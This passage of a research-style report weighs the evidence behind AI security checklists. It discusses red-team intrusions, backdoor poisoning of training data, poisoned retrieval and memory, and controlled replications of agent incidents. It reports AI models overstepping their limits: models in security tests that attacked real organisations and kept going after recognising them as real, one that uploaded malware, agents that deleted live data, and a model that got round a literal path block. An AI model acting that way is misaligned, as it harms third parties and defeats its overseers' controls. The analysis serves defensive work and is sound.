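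Criminals do use stolen credentials in that way. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who broke into a system through an old flaw in Laravel, a tool for building websites, took its cloud credentials and checked which AI models they could reach with them. Sysdig also found signs that the intruders were using software that could be used to sell other people access to the victim's account. It calculated that an attack of this kind could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That is a worst case, which assumes that the attackers use an expensive model up to its limit in several regions.

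The flaw in Laravel had been public since 2021, and an update would have fixed it. A credential without permission to run models could not have been used this way. A spending limit would have reduced the loss but not prevented the theft.

There is clearly demand for cheap access to models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes hackers who automatically register accounts, use up free trials and combine many accounts behind a single connection, and notes that the same tools could be used to resell access without permission. Most of the activity it describes involves abused trials and pooled accounts, so this evidence doesn't establish how common stolen keys are.

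Kodathala's gateway can also keep keys away from the agent. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway supplies the real key only after approving the action. Malware on the agent's computer would then find no long-lived keys to steal. Kodathala acknowledges, however, that an intruder who takes over the gateway gets everything stored there. LiteLLM illustrates this risk, since a program that connects to many model providers is likely to hold a key for each.

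### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral did the work under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems, so it counts as a red-team result, though the data was real.

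Anthropic confirmed the access but disputes its importance. It says the agents reached only a limited set of systems and did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems contained business contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners.

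The 12-hour figure is also disputed, or at least incomplete. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral measured only the successful part. Readers need both figures to judge how well Anthropic's defences held up.

The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an obvious interest in the dispute. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies use it as a contractor. Anthropic sells AI to customers who care about security.

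Some controls did work. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. 凤凰网科技 reports that he thought the findings were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but called this a difficult problem many companies share.

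Neither side has identified the suppliers or the flaws, so the missing control can't be named more precisely. If an employee's login had too much access, the remedy would be narrower permissions. If a supplier had left a flaw unrepaired, Anthropic could only have limited what that supplier's software could reach.

### What the AI lists add to older advice

The following comparison sets ordinary security advice beside what AI guidance contributes in each case.

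| Case | Long-standing advice | What AI guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Confirm who published a package, and review updates | MCP servers are suppliers too and belong in the inventory |
| LiteLLM | Fix the versions in use, and keep powerful keys out of build systems | Very little, except a reminder that model gateways hold valuable keys |
| OpenClaw skills | Install from trusted sources, and run new software with few rights | Plain-language instructions can be hostile, so scanning only the code isn't enough |
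| Moltbook | Restrict who can read each record in a database | Agents may put keys in messages, where nobody expects to find them |
| Stolen cloud credentials | Install updates, replace old keys and watch for unusual use | Limit spending on models |
| Anthropic's suppliers | Assess suppliers, and limit what their software can reach | Nothing specific, since the agents got in through ordinary business software |

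In most rows, the older advice would have helped more than the AI guidance, which mainly shows readers where to apply it. That is useful to a security team that keeps a careful list of its suppliers but has never thought to include the MCP servers its developers install. It would be less useful if developers treated an AI checklist as a substitute for the older lists, which contain far more detail on databases and credentials.

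OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure recommends advanced techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but for misconfiguration it mostly refers readers to an older OWASP list on APIs. That reference is correct, but Moltbook's developers needed the basic database rule far more than new cryptography. An entry that began with "sign in as a stranger and try to read another user's record" would probably prevent more leaks.

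Hostile skills are the clearest case where AI guidance adds something new. A conventional scanner looks for harmful code and can miss a plain sentence telling the agent to upload the user's files, so a reviewer has to read a skill's instructions as though they were a program.

These cases can't show that the lists predicted anything. OWASP published its agentic list in December 2025, after the postmark-mcp attack. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* quotes a security company that had two of its discoveries cited in the list. Including known attacks is a sensible way to write a checklist, but it guarantees that those attacks will match. A fairer test would use later attacks, such as the LiteLLM campaign. That campaign fits the list's supply chain entry, but it would also have fitted most supply chain advice from the previous decade.

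### Neglected basics and greater reach

Some security specialists conclude that AI applications mostly suffer from the same neglected basics as other software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings are good support for this. In early 2026 the group saw no attackers with a breakthrough method of defeating the core security of leading models. The attackers it did see relied on traditional supply chain tactics. Its evidence comes from Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Google's Gemini model and its own research. These sources are closer to real crime than a laboratory test, but investigators mostly see attacks that somebody noticed, and a stolen key leaves clearer traces than a manipulated summary.

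Kodathala reaches a similar view from a red-team exercise in which 20 researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks. Kodathala classifies seven of the exercise's 11 case studies as failures to check who was asking or what they were allowed to do. Two more involved exhausted resources. Kodathala's product checks identity and permissions, and another reader might have classified some of the seven as prompt injection.

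The Agent Incident Registry seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kumar and colleagues classified 69 of their 487 records as exposures in which the AI system was the target and took no action itself. Of these, 29 involved realized harm, about 16% of the 184 harmful records. In another 124 harmful records, the agent acted.

But the registry's categories don't separate basic mistakes from new ones. The deletion of Replit's database is classed as an agent acting, although following the old rule of keeping test and live systems apart would have prevented it. The registry also leaves out many of the most ordinary break-ins because they involve no mechanism specific to agents, so it can't be used to work out what share of losses comes from neglected basics.

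Breach surveys have not settled the question either. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report is one of the few that report on AI systems separately. It draws on interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. About 13% (roughly 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those (roughly 76) lacked proper access controls for AI.

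The 97% would be a strong sign that access controls matter if only 40% of organisations without an AI breach lacked them, but it would be almost no evidence of their effect if 95% did. IBM's headline figure doesn't include that comparison. Kodathala cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations had an agent security incident in the previous year, but that figure includes suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones.

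The main reply to the argument about basics is that an agent makes an old mistake more damaging. An agent may hold keys to email, files and a database at once, so an attacker who steals those keys can get into all three. The agent may also find and use an opening that a conventional program would not.

The second possibility has happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The Record reports that the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. According to GovTech, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Across four runs, it obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising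 that the system was real.

In another of the tests, a model uploaded malware to a public download site, where 15 systems downloaded it in about an hour. The affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions themselves. Leaving a connection open is one of the oldest mistakes in network security, but the usual risk on an idle test machine is that an outsider finds the connection, whereas here the threat was the model running inside. The testers could have checked for open connections simply by trying to load a public website from each machine before starting.

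These agents had been set up to attack systems, so they are poor evidence about an office assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group says criminals who take over a company's AI systems could gain greater reach, for example by using an internal model to find and collect sensitive files, but it doesn't report a case of this.

The argument also fits some incidents badly. In the postmark-mcp case, AI changed who installed the package and how carefully they checked it more than it changed what the package could do. Koi describes MCP servers as different from regular packages because an assistant uses them hundreds of times without noticing anything wrong. But the ordinary software that sends a shop's order confirmations also runs hundreds of times without noticing anything wrong, and a malicious line of code in it would copy every email too, probably more of them.

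The two views imply much the same work for developers. The basics come first, whether most losses come from neglecting them or agents make basic mistakes more damaging. If the second view is right, the agents with the widest access deserve attention first.

### Poisoned training data

Some risks on the lists, such as data poisoning, are known mainly from laboratories. In this attack, someone adds material to a model's training data. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. The attack is plausible because developers who collect text from the public web can't read all of it.

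In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so a model with a working backdoor would produce nonsense whenever its input contained the phrase.

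With 100 documents the backdoor was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every size. This was surprising because the larger models also saw much more clean text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. The arithmetic shows how different the two assumptions are:

- The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.
- The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.0035% of its data.
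- The largest trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the same poison made up only 0.00016%.
- If the required percentage had been constant, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The finding is relevant to checklists because an attacker could write 250 documents in an afternoon, and a check for a suspiciously large share of similar text would be unlikely to detect them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the danger to an ordinary application. Producing nonsense is a mild harm, and the researchers did not show that a fixed number of documents would be enough to cause more complicated behaviour or to affect the largest commercial models. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training data, then present the trigger to a finished application.

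Most application developers don't train models from scratch, so OWASP's advice to record where training data came from is aimed mainly at model companies and businesses that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). A letting agency that buys access to a commercial model can't inspect the model's training data. It can only ask what checks the supplier makes and test how the application behaves.

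### Poisoned retrieval stores

Many more developers run a retrieval store, the collection of documents that an application searches before it answers. The application converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the user's question. It then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, usually with cosine similarity:

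similarity = (**q** · **d**) ÷ (|**q**| × |**d**|)

Here **q** is the question's embedding and **d** is the passage's. The application gives the model the few passages with the highest scores. Similarity measures only whether a passage is about the right subject, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

To succeed, a planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the application to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five passages for each chosen question in collections of millions of texts. The model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model received only the highest-scoring passages. If an application retrieves five passages, an attacker who plants five good ones may supply all the evidence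 the model receives.

The attacker in that experiment chose the questions in advance and could add text to the collection. Whether this is realistic depends on the application. If the letting agency's assistant stores incoming email alongside the agency's own policies, a fraudster could send five messages, each "confirming" a new account for tenants' deposits. When a tenant asks where to pay, the search may rank those messages above the genuine policy, which mentions the account only once. The assistant could exclude the emails by searching for payment details only in documents that staff had approved.

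Retrieval stores can also expose data without any poisoning. When a company copies files into a store, the files don't always keep their original access permissions. OWASP advises developers to apply permissions within the store, which is specific enough to check. A reviewer can remove a test user's access to a file and then, as that user, ask the assistant about its contents. The same test works for deleted files, since copies may remain in the store.

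### Poisoned memory

An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later ones. If an attacker gets a false note saved, it can influence answers long after the page or email that caused it is gone. Unlike poisoned training data, a false note doesn't change the model, so deleting the note removes the problem.

Companies have tried this outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Microsoft described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request. The request asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found about 50 such requests from 31 companies. The companies were mostly ordinary businesses looking for an advantage, much like the site owners whose planted instructions Google found on the web.

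The finding documents attempts, but not how many assistants saved the note or how many people later bought something because of it. Still, the evidence for memory poisoning is stronger than the evidence for poisoned training data, since researchers found real organisations trying memory poisoning on the public. The attempts also took little effort, because a company only needs to add a link to its website. An attacker who poisons training data has to wait months to learn whether anything happened.

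A useful checklist entry would require the application to show the user each new note the assistant saves, record which page or message it came from, and make it easy to delete. A reviewer could ask the assistant to summarise a page containing a harmless instruction to remember a made-up fact, then open a new conversation and see whether the fact appears. A stricter entry would require the user to approve each note before it is saved, but users might soon do this as automatically as they approve other requests.

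### Whether anyone has tested the checks

Checklists recommend several ways to establish provenance, meaning where data or software came from. Signatures and hashes can reliably show that a file is the one its publisher released, so they would catch a package altered on its way to the user. They would not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack, because the malicious line of code came from the publisher. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers were inside the projects' own systems, where a signing process may sign whatever it receives.

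A bill of materials, which is an inventory of an application's components, lets a company find out within minutes whether it uses LiteLLM, though it doesn't prevent an attack. It would be more useful if it included versions and installation times, since the hostile builds were available for only three hours. An auditor should judge it by how quickly the company can use it to answer such questions, and could time a search for a randomly chosen package.

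Checks on the content of data have been tested harder, with less encouraging results. Zou and colleagues tried several defences against poisoned retrieval stores, including rewording the question, removing duplicates and looking for unnatural-sounding text, and found none sufficient. These were research defences, but they resemble the "data validation" that checklists recommend without specifying what it should detect. A rule about who may add documents to the store doesn't rely on spotting false content, which is hard when, for example, a well-written email gives a false bank account.

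Field evidence on any of these checks is scarce. A review by Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on working commercial services at less than half the rate at which they test attacks. The review treats the supply chain as a boundary between a model company and its suppliers of data, models and software. This leaves out much of what went wrong in the postmark-mcp case, where the application's developer chose the supplier.

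A company could produce some of the missing evidence itself. It could put 50 harmless but false documents, each with a unique code, into the sources that feed its retrieval store, and count how many reach the store. If 45 do, the data checks are stopping few false documents. If none do, the company should find out how many genuine documents the same checks rejected.

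## How the guidance is validated

Publishers of AI security checklists rely on expert judgment and on tests that do not measure harm. When they release a list, they seldom have results like those a company gets by planting 50 false documents in its own sources to see how well its data checks work.

### Checks before and after publication

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
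| Expert vote | Which risks practitioners worry about, including new ones | Whether those risks cause the most harm |
| Public consultation | Which advice readers find unclear or unworkable | Whether the advice works |
| Peer review | Mistakes in method or arithmetic | Whether a result holds for other applications |
| Crosswalk | Where two lists overlap | Whether either list is right |
| Red teaming | That an attack works on a particular application | That an application is safe because the testers failed |
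| Benchmark | How systems compare on the same tasks | How they handle problems the tasks leave out |

OWASP, which publishes the best-known list, gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight in 2026. Voters can recognise a new risk before any database records it. But they read the same incident reports and earlier editions of the list, so 500 votes are much weaker evidence than 500 independent observations.

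Red teaming is less objective than its numbers make it look. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible. They recommend repeating the test and treating the result as a rough figure. They also warn against comparing applications on this rate alone, because a banking chatbot might do well or badly on questions unrelated to banking.

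Many of the people who check this guidance have commercial interests. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has corporate sponsors, some of which sell AI security products. Srivastava and colleagues work for Infosys, an IT services company. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security for agents. They planned a correction process for their registry that would be independent of the company, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. People who sell security often know the attacks best, so their work is still worth considering, but their interests are a good reason to prefer results that somebody else can reproduce.

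### How ordinary security tests its lists

OWASP's older Top 10, for web applications, has a firmer basis than its LLM list. For the 2021 edition, organisations that test software contributed results from more than 500,000 applications. OWASP calculated an incidence rate for each type of flaw:

incidence rate = applications with at least one instance of the flaw ÷ applications tested for it

An application with 4,000 instances of a flaw counts once, so a scanner that reports the same mistake on every page can't distort the ranking. Eight of the ten categories came from the data, and the other two came from a survey of practitioners, because testing tools can find only the flaws they are programmed to detect. The 2025 edition again combined the two sources, with data from about 2.8 million applications.

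The incidence rate has a denominator, which OWASP's collection of AI incidents lacks. But the rate measures flaws rather than losses, and the contributors' customers are not a random sample of websites.

An AI security list could use the same method for some entries. For example, testers could report how many of the LLM applications they examined let one user read another's files. The method would work badly for prompt injection, because nearly every application might fail if the testers kept trying, and the incidence rate would then depend on how long they tried.

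The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, uses a different approach to rank the 153 safeguards in version 8 of its CIS Controls. Its Community Defense Model, last revised in 2021, works in four steps:

1. Choose common types of attack from published incident reports, such as ransomware.
2. List the techniques that each type uses, from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on conventional systems.
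3. Record which safeguards defend against each technique.
4. Calculate the share of techniques that at least one safeguard covers.

A basic set of 56 safeguards covers 78% of the techniques in ransomware attacks, and the full set covers 92%. A small company can therefore get most of the coverage from just over a third of the safeguards. The 78% figure doesn't show how many ransomware attacks the basic set would stop, because that depends on whether the safeguards block a step the attack needs. The figure also depends on experts' opinions about which safeguard defends against which technique.

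Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, built something similar from MITRE ATLAS. An assessor scores each of a project's controls from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each attack technique is. Two people who enter the same scores always get the same ratings, which is an improvement on a narrative checklist.

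The evaluation shows less about security. Huang and colleagues raised selected control scores to the maximum in five open-source projects, and an overall index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another. They had proved that stronger controls can never raise a feasibility rating under their rules, so the index could only fall or stay the same. They state that the framework doesn't predict incident rates.

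### Cyber Essentials and the careful-firm problem

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closer to measuring harm. It certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and malware protection. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) assessed 200 vulnerabilities against the networks of four small businesses and judged that the controls would at least partly mitigate about 99% of them. Like the CIS figures, this is an estimate of what the controls could stop.

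Insurance data reflects actual losses. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls may not explain the whole difference, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have made fewer claims even without one.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their claim rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If 20% of uncertified firms are careful, their claim rate is 8.2%. Certified firms would have a 77% lower claim rate even though certification had prevented no claims.

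The wealth manager St. James's Place required more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version of the certificate, and reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Because these businesses had no choice, careful firms could not select themselves into the group. But the figure compares the same businesses before and after, so it may also reflect other changes in the same period, such as safer software from their suppliers.

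It is reasonable to recommend the controls because they are cheap and all this evidence supports them, but how much of the 92% they cause is still unknown. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that simple comparisons can also err the other way, making more security appear to cause more compromises, as could happen if the most targeted firms buy the most protection.

Even for ordinary security, Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found no authority that collects the evidence and ranks controls by effectiveness. In the studies they reviewed, the best results consistently came from attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach). Prompt software updates came second. Both researchers list the cyber insurer Coalition as an affiliation, which gives them access to relevant experience but also a commercial interest.

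### Claims that no observation can refute

Much security advice takes the form "you must do X to be secure". Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation could prove such a claim wrong.

To say that a control is necessary is to say that every application that will never be attacked has that control. Refuting this would require finding an application that lacks the control and will never be attacked. Nobody can identify one, because an application that has been safe for years could still be attacked tomorrow.

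If the letting agency runs its payment assistant for five years without an injection filter and loses nothing, a filter vendor can still say that the attack hasn't come yet. Similarly, Herley reports using a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

A claim that says only that a control "improves security" is hard to disprove. Even if people with and without the control have the same outcomes, its defenders can reasonably argue that it is a backup that matters only when something else fails, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the attack is so rare that a difference would show only among millions of users.

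Each excuse can be true, but together they mean that new evidence can only add controls to a list, never remove them. OWASP has to drop a risk when it adds another because it limits its list to ten entries, but it has no such limit on the advice under each entry.

Herley's solution is to claim something about outcomes and to state the conditions in advance:

outcome(with X, under stated conditions) is better than outcome(without X, under the same conditions)

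The rule "Payment assistants must refuse unknown accounts" has to be restated as a prediction before it can be tested. One such prediction is that, among assistants that read invoices from outside, those that refuse unknown accounts will lose less than half as much to fraud over a year as those that accept them. The prediction would be wrong if both groups lost the same amount.

A single successful attack can also refute the claim that a control is sufficient. The adaptive attacks that broke most of the published defences against prompt injection were therefore a fair test of whether those defences were sufficient, but they could not show whether an application needs a filter.

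Herley says his argument doesn't make untested advice bad. Moltbook's developers did not need a trial to know that strangers shouldn't be able to read every record in their database, and following that rule takes little effort once someone has set it up. Herley points out that waste is worst when a measure keeps using resources, especially human effort. By that reasoning, approval prompts deserve testing before almost anything else on the AI lists, because people have to answer them every day.

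The problem extends beyond checklists. Herley and van Oorschot found in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that security researchers make little use of practices that other sciences agree on.

### Why incident reports rarely test a control

For 390 of the 487 records (80%) in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources contain no information on how a control performed, so analysts can't learn from those incidents whether it helps. Kumar and colleagues sensibly record these as unknown, since a report without any mention of an approval step isn't evidence that none existed.

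The registry has too many unknowns to answer even simple questions. For example, if an approval step had failed in 20 of the 97 informative records, the total across all 487 records could be anywhere from 20 to 410, or 4% to 84%. None of the records include information on how much access the agent's tools had, so an analyst can't use the registry's labels to check whether victims had followed the advice on least privilege.

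Poor logging accounts for some of this silence. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a research agent that produced a false report. The agent's log recorded its plan, the web pages it visited and its calls to the model. From this, the analyst could suspect that someone had poisoned the agent's document store, but could not identify the line of code that first brought in the false content. The log ruled out 377 of the 1,895 places where outside data could enter the program, and checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

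Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that groups these places by the kind of source they read from, such as a web page or the application's own memory. The analyst can then examine only the code that reads the document store and trace the data from there to the damage. In all eight attack cases, across five applications, Origin narrowed the search to the one correct entry point. It needs the application's source code and some labels from its developers. It covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps, which excludes agents like OpenClaw that choose their next step as they run.

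The study suggests that logging the name and source of each document when it enters the application would be a better rule than "log what the agent does", because an investigator could then find a poisoned file and remove it. A reviewer could test the logs by planting a harmless false document and asking the team to trace it.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks avoid the problem of missing records because researchers control everything in them, but they can still test only a narrow set of situations. Kumar and colleagues found this when they compared the InjecAgent benchmark with their registry. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases place an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, so none of them test accidents, and they cover only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces.

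| Type of application | InjecAgent cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The registry's nine other attack surfaces | 0 | 0% |

The surfaces with no cases include MCP servers, add-on skills, memory stores and multi-agent systems, where some of the best-documented attacks took place.

The benchmark's designers created its 1,054 test cases by pairing each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker cases, so the total overstates the benchmark's variety. Another user tool would add 62 test cases but no new kind of attack. The shares in the table likewise reflect how many tools of each type the designers chose, not how often attackers target each type.

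The mapping involves some judgment, because InjecAgent runs in a generic test program and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which real products its tools resemble. InjecAgent's narrow scope is reasonable for a test of indirect prompt injection, but a good score is not evidence that an agent is safe in general.

### Rebuilding incidents with a control

The most informative new evidence comes from experiments that rebuild real incidents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues began with 253 reports of incidents involving agents. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 reports and found that the sources contradicted two. AI agents then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents.

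Each replication gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment that contains the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit case, the hazard is a set of software tests that use the live database. All but two of the replications also have a control version, usually identical except that it lacks the hazard. A program inspects the files, accounts and messages afterwards to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The estimated effect is a simple difference:

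effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In the replication of the Medicare portal breach, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions, an estimated effect of 93 percentage points. Across all replications, five current models caused harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it.

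Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced 89% of the replications. That figure combines several kinds of result:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Statistically clear effect on current models | 32 |
| Some harm by current models, but no statistically clear effect | 23 |
| Harm by current models, with no control to compare | 2 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models, or after changes to the replication | 39 |
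| No harm by any model | 12 |

Current models repeated the harm on the first attempt in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). The larger figure shows that most of the reports describe mistakes some model can make. The 53% is more relevant to a developer choosing a model today.

The team also tested controls taken from the incident reports or from vendors' repairs. For some of them, it then changed the attack or hazard to get around the control. These totals combine the five models:

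| Control | Sessions with harm | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as permitted lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The table supports the general advice to put limits outside the model, but it also shows that a limit can be too literal. One check blocked the paths on a website's published list of forbidden pages. When the team put the data at a path that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, fetched it every time.

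The table doesn't rank the four controls reliably, because the team tested them on different incidents. The perfect score for confirmation in particular overstates how well it would work in practice, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired, unlike a real user who faces many prompts. GPT-5.6-luna also finished fewer of its tasks with confirmation (26%) than with no defence (40%).

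The team chose all the controls after learning what had gone wrong, which gave it an advantage over a developer using a checklist, who has to choose controls before an accident happens.

One replication compared two ways of handling an MCP tool that changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the application remembered the approval by the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the tool's description before every call. A checklist entry such as "Require approval for new tools" would describe both versions, and the comparison is precise enough to support a better entry that requires the hash check. That check would probably not have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, though, because the attacker changed the package's code and had no need to change the description.

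Wang and colleagues also found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in their collection (86%) had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. In the Agent Incident Registry's main group, 42% of incidents had no attacker. The shares differ at least partly because Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, and counted attack campaigns described in threat reports separately. Accidents caused much of the documented harm in both collections, but neither gives a dependable percentage.

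Twelve replications of published prompt injection exploits led to harm in only 2 of 180 sessions with current models, and the EchoLeak replication did not work on any model. These results need similar caution because the attacks used fixed text that did not change after a failed attempt, and in many sessions the text never reached the model.

There are also doubts about the replications. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. Seven of the replications that current models repeated had no control that differed only in the hazard. The simulations may also differ from finished products. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All the harm came from one incident, in which the agent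 copied placeholders for cloud files and then deleted the originals. In the Replit scenario, both products asked for permission and deleted nothing.

Even a perfect replication can't show how often a hazard arises in ordinary use. That number matters as much as the effect of the control:

incidents prevented = times the hazard arises × reduction in the harm rate

Suppose a control reduces the chance of harm from 30% to 3% whenever an agent encounters a shared database. If this happens in 10 out of 10,000 sessions, the control prevents about three incidents. If it happens in 500 of them, the control prevents 135. Replications can provide the two harm rates, but only companies that run agents can provide the number of sessions in which agents encounter a shared database.

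Replications are still a practical check for publishers. They cost an average of $3.28 each to build, and running the full set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. OWASP could test a proposed control this way before recommending it.

### Government guidance, audits and insurance

The US government has started to ask for evidence about AI agents but has published little specific guidance. NIST opened a public consultation in January 2026 with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to CIO Dive, respondents had 60 days to send examples, case studies and recommendations from their experience building and running agents.

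In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They also agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

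This is useful evidence of what the industry wants, but it can't show which controls work, and some respondents had an obvious stake. Cybersecurity Dive quotes BSA and TechNet, trade groups that represent technology companies. BSA argued that fixed policies are hard to enforce because agents switch between tools. That may well be right, but it needs to be tested, not just endorsed by more respondents.

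NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supporting guidance. These overlays could fix much of the vagueness in NIST's broader AI framework.

Progress has been slow for agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. Its 20 October 2026 update to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, with no draft for either. The update mainly changed the name, because a September executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

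Outside audits may arrive sooner. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

An auditor can establish that a control exists and that staff use it, which is more than a company's own statement proves. But auditors who examine six large companies won't learn much about the thousands of businesses that build applications on those companies' models. They also won't be able to measure harm unless the standards require the right records. It would be useful to require a short report after every serious incident, listing the controls in place and whether each one worked. Auditors could then check those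 reports, which would supply the information about controls that the public record now lacks in four cases out of five.

Insurers may eventually have better data than anyone, because they know how many customers they cover, which controls those customers claim to have and what they lose. Little of this data is public for AI. Leung and colleagues examined how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 AI threats, using insurers' public statements rather than paid claims. They count a threat such as hallucination as covered if a product page names it, though the policy might not pay out. The study doesn't test whether the controls insurers ask for reduce losses. Claims data would help with that, but only if analysts accounted for the possibility that careful firms may both adopt more controls and have fewer losses anyway, a problem that also affects the evidence on Cyber Essentials.

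### A study that could measure harm

A company that hosts coding agents could measure the effect of one control by introducing it in stages. A good candidate is the separation Replit announced between agents and the live database. If the company hosted 10,000 suitable projects, it could introduce the separation for a randomly chosen half in January and for the rest in July.

- **Comparison group:** the 5,000 projects that wait until July. Random choice makes it likely that both groups contain similar shares of careful customers.
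- **Outcome:** the share of projects that lose or corrupt live data in the first six months. The company would count these from its records of database repairs and restored backups, not from customers' complaints. It should include cases where a user copies an agent's faulty change to the live database by hand, because the control may only move the harm.
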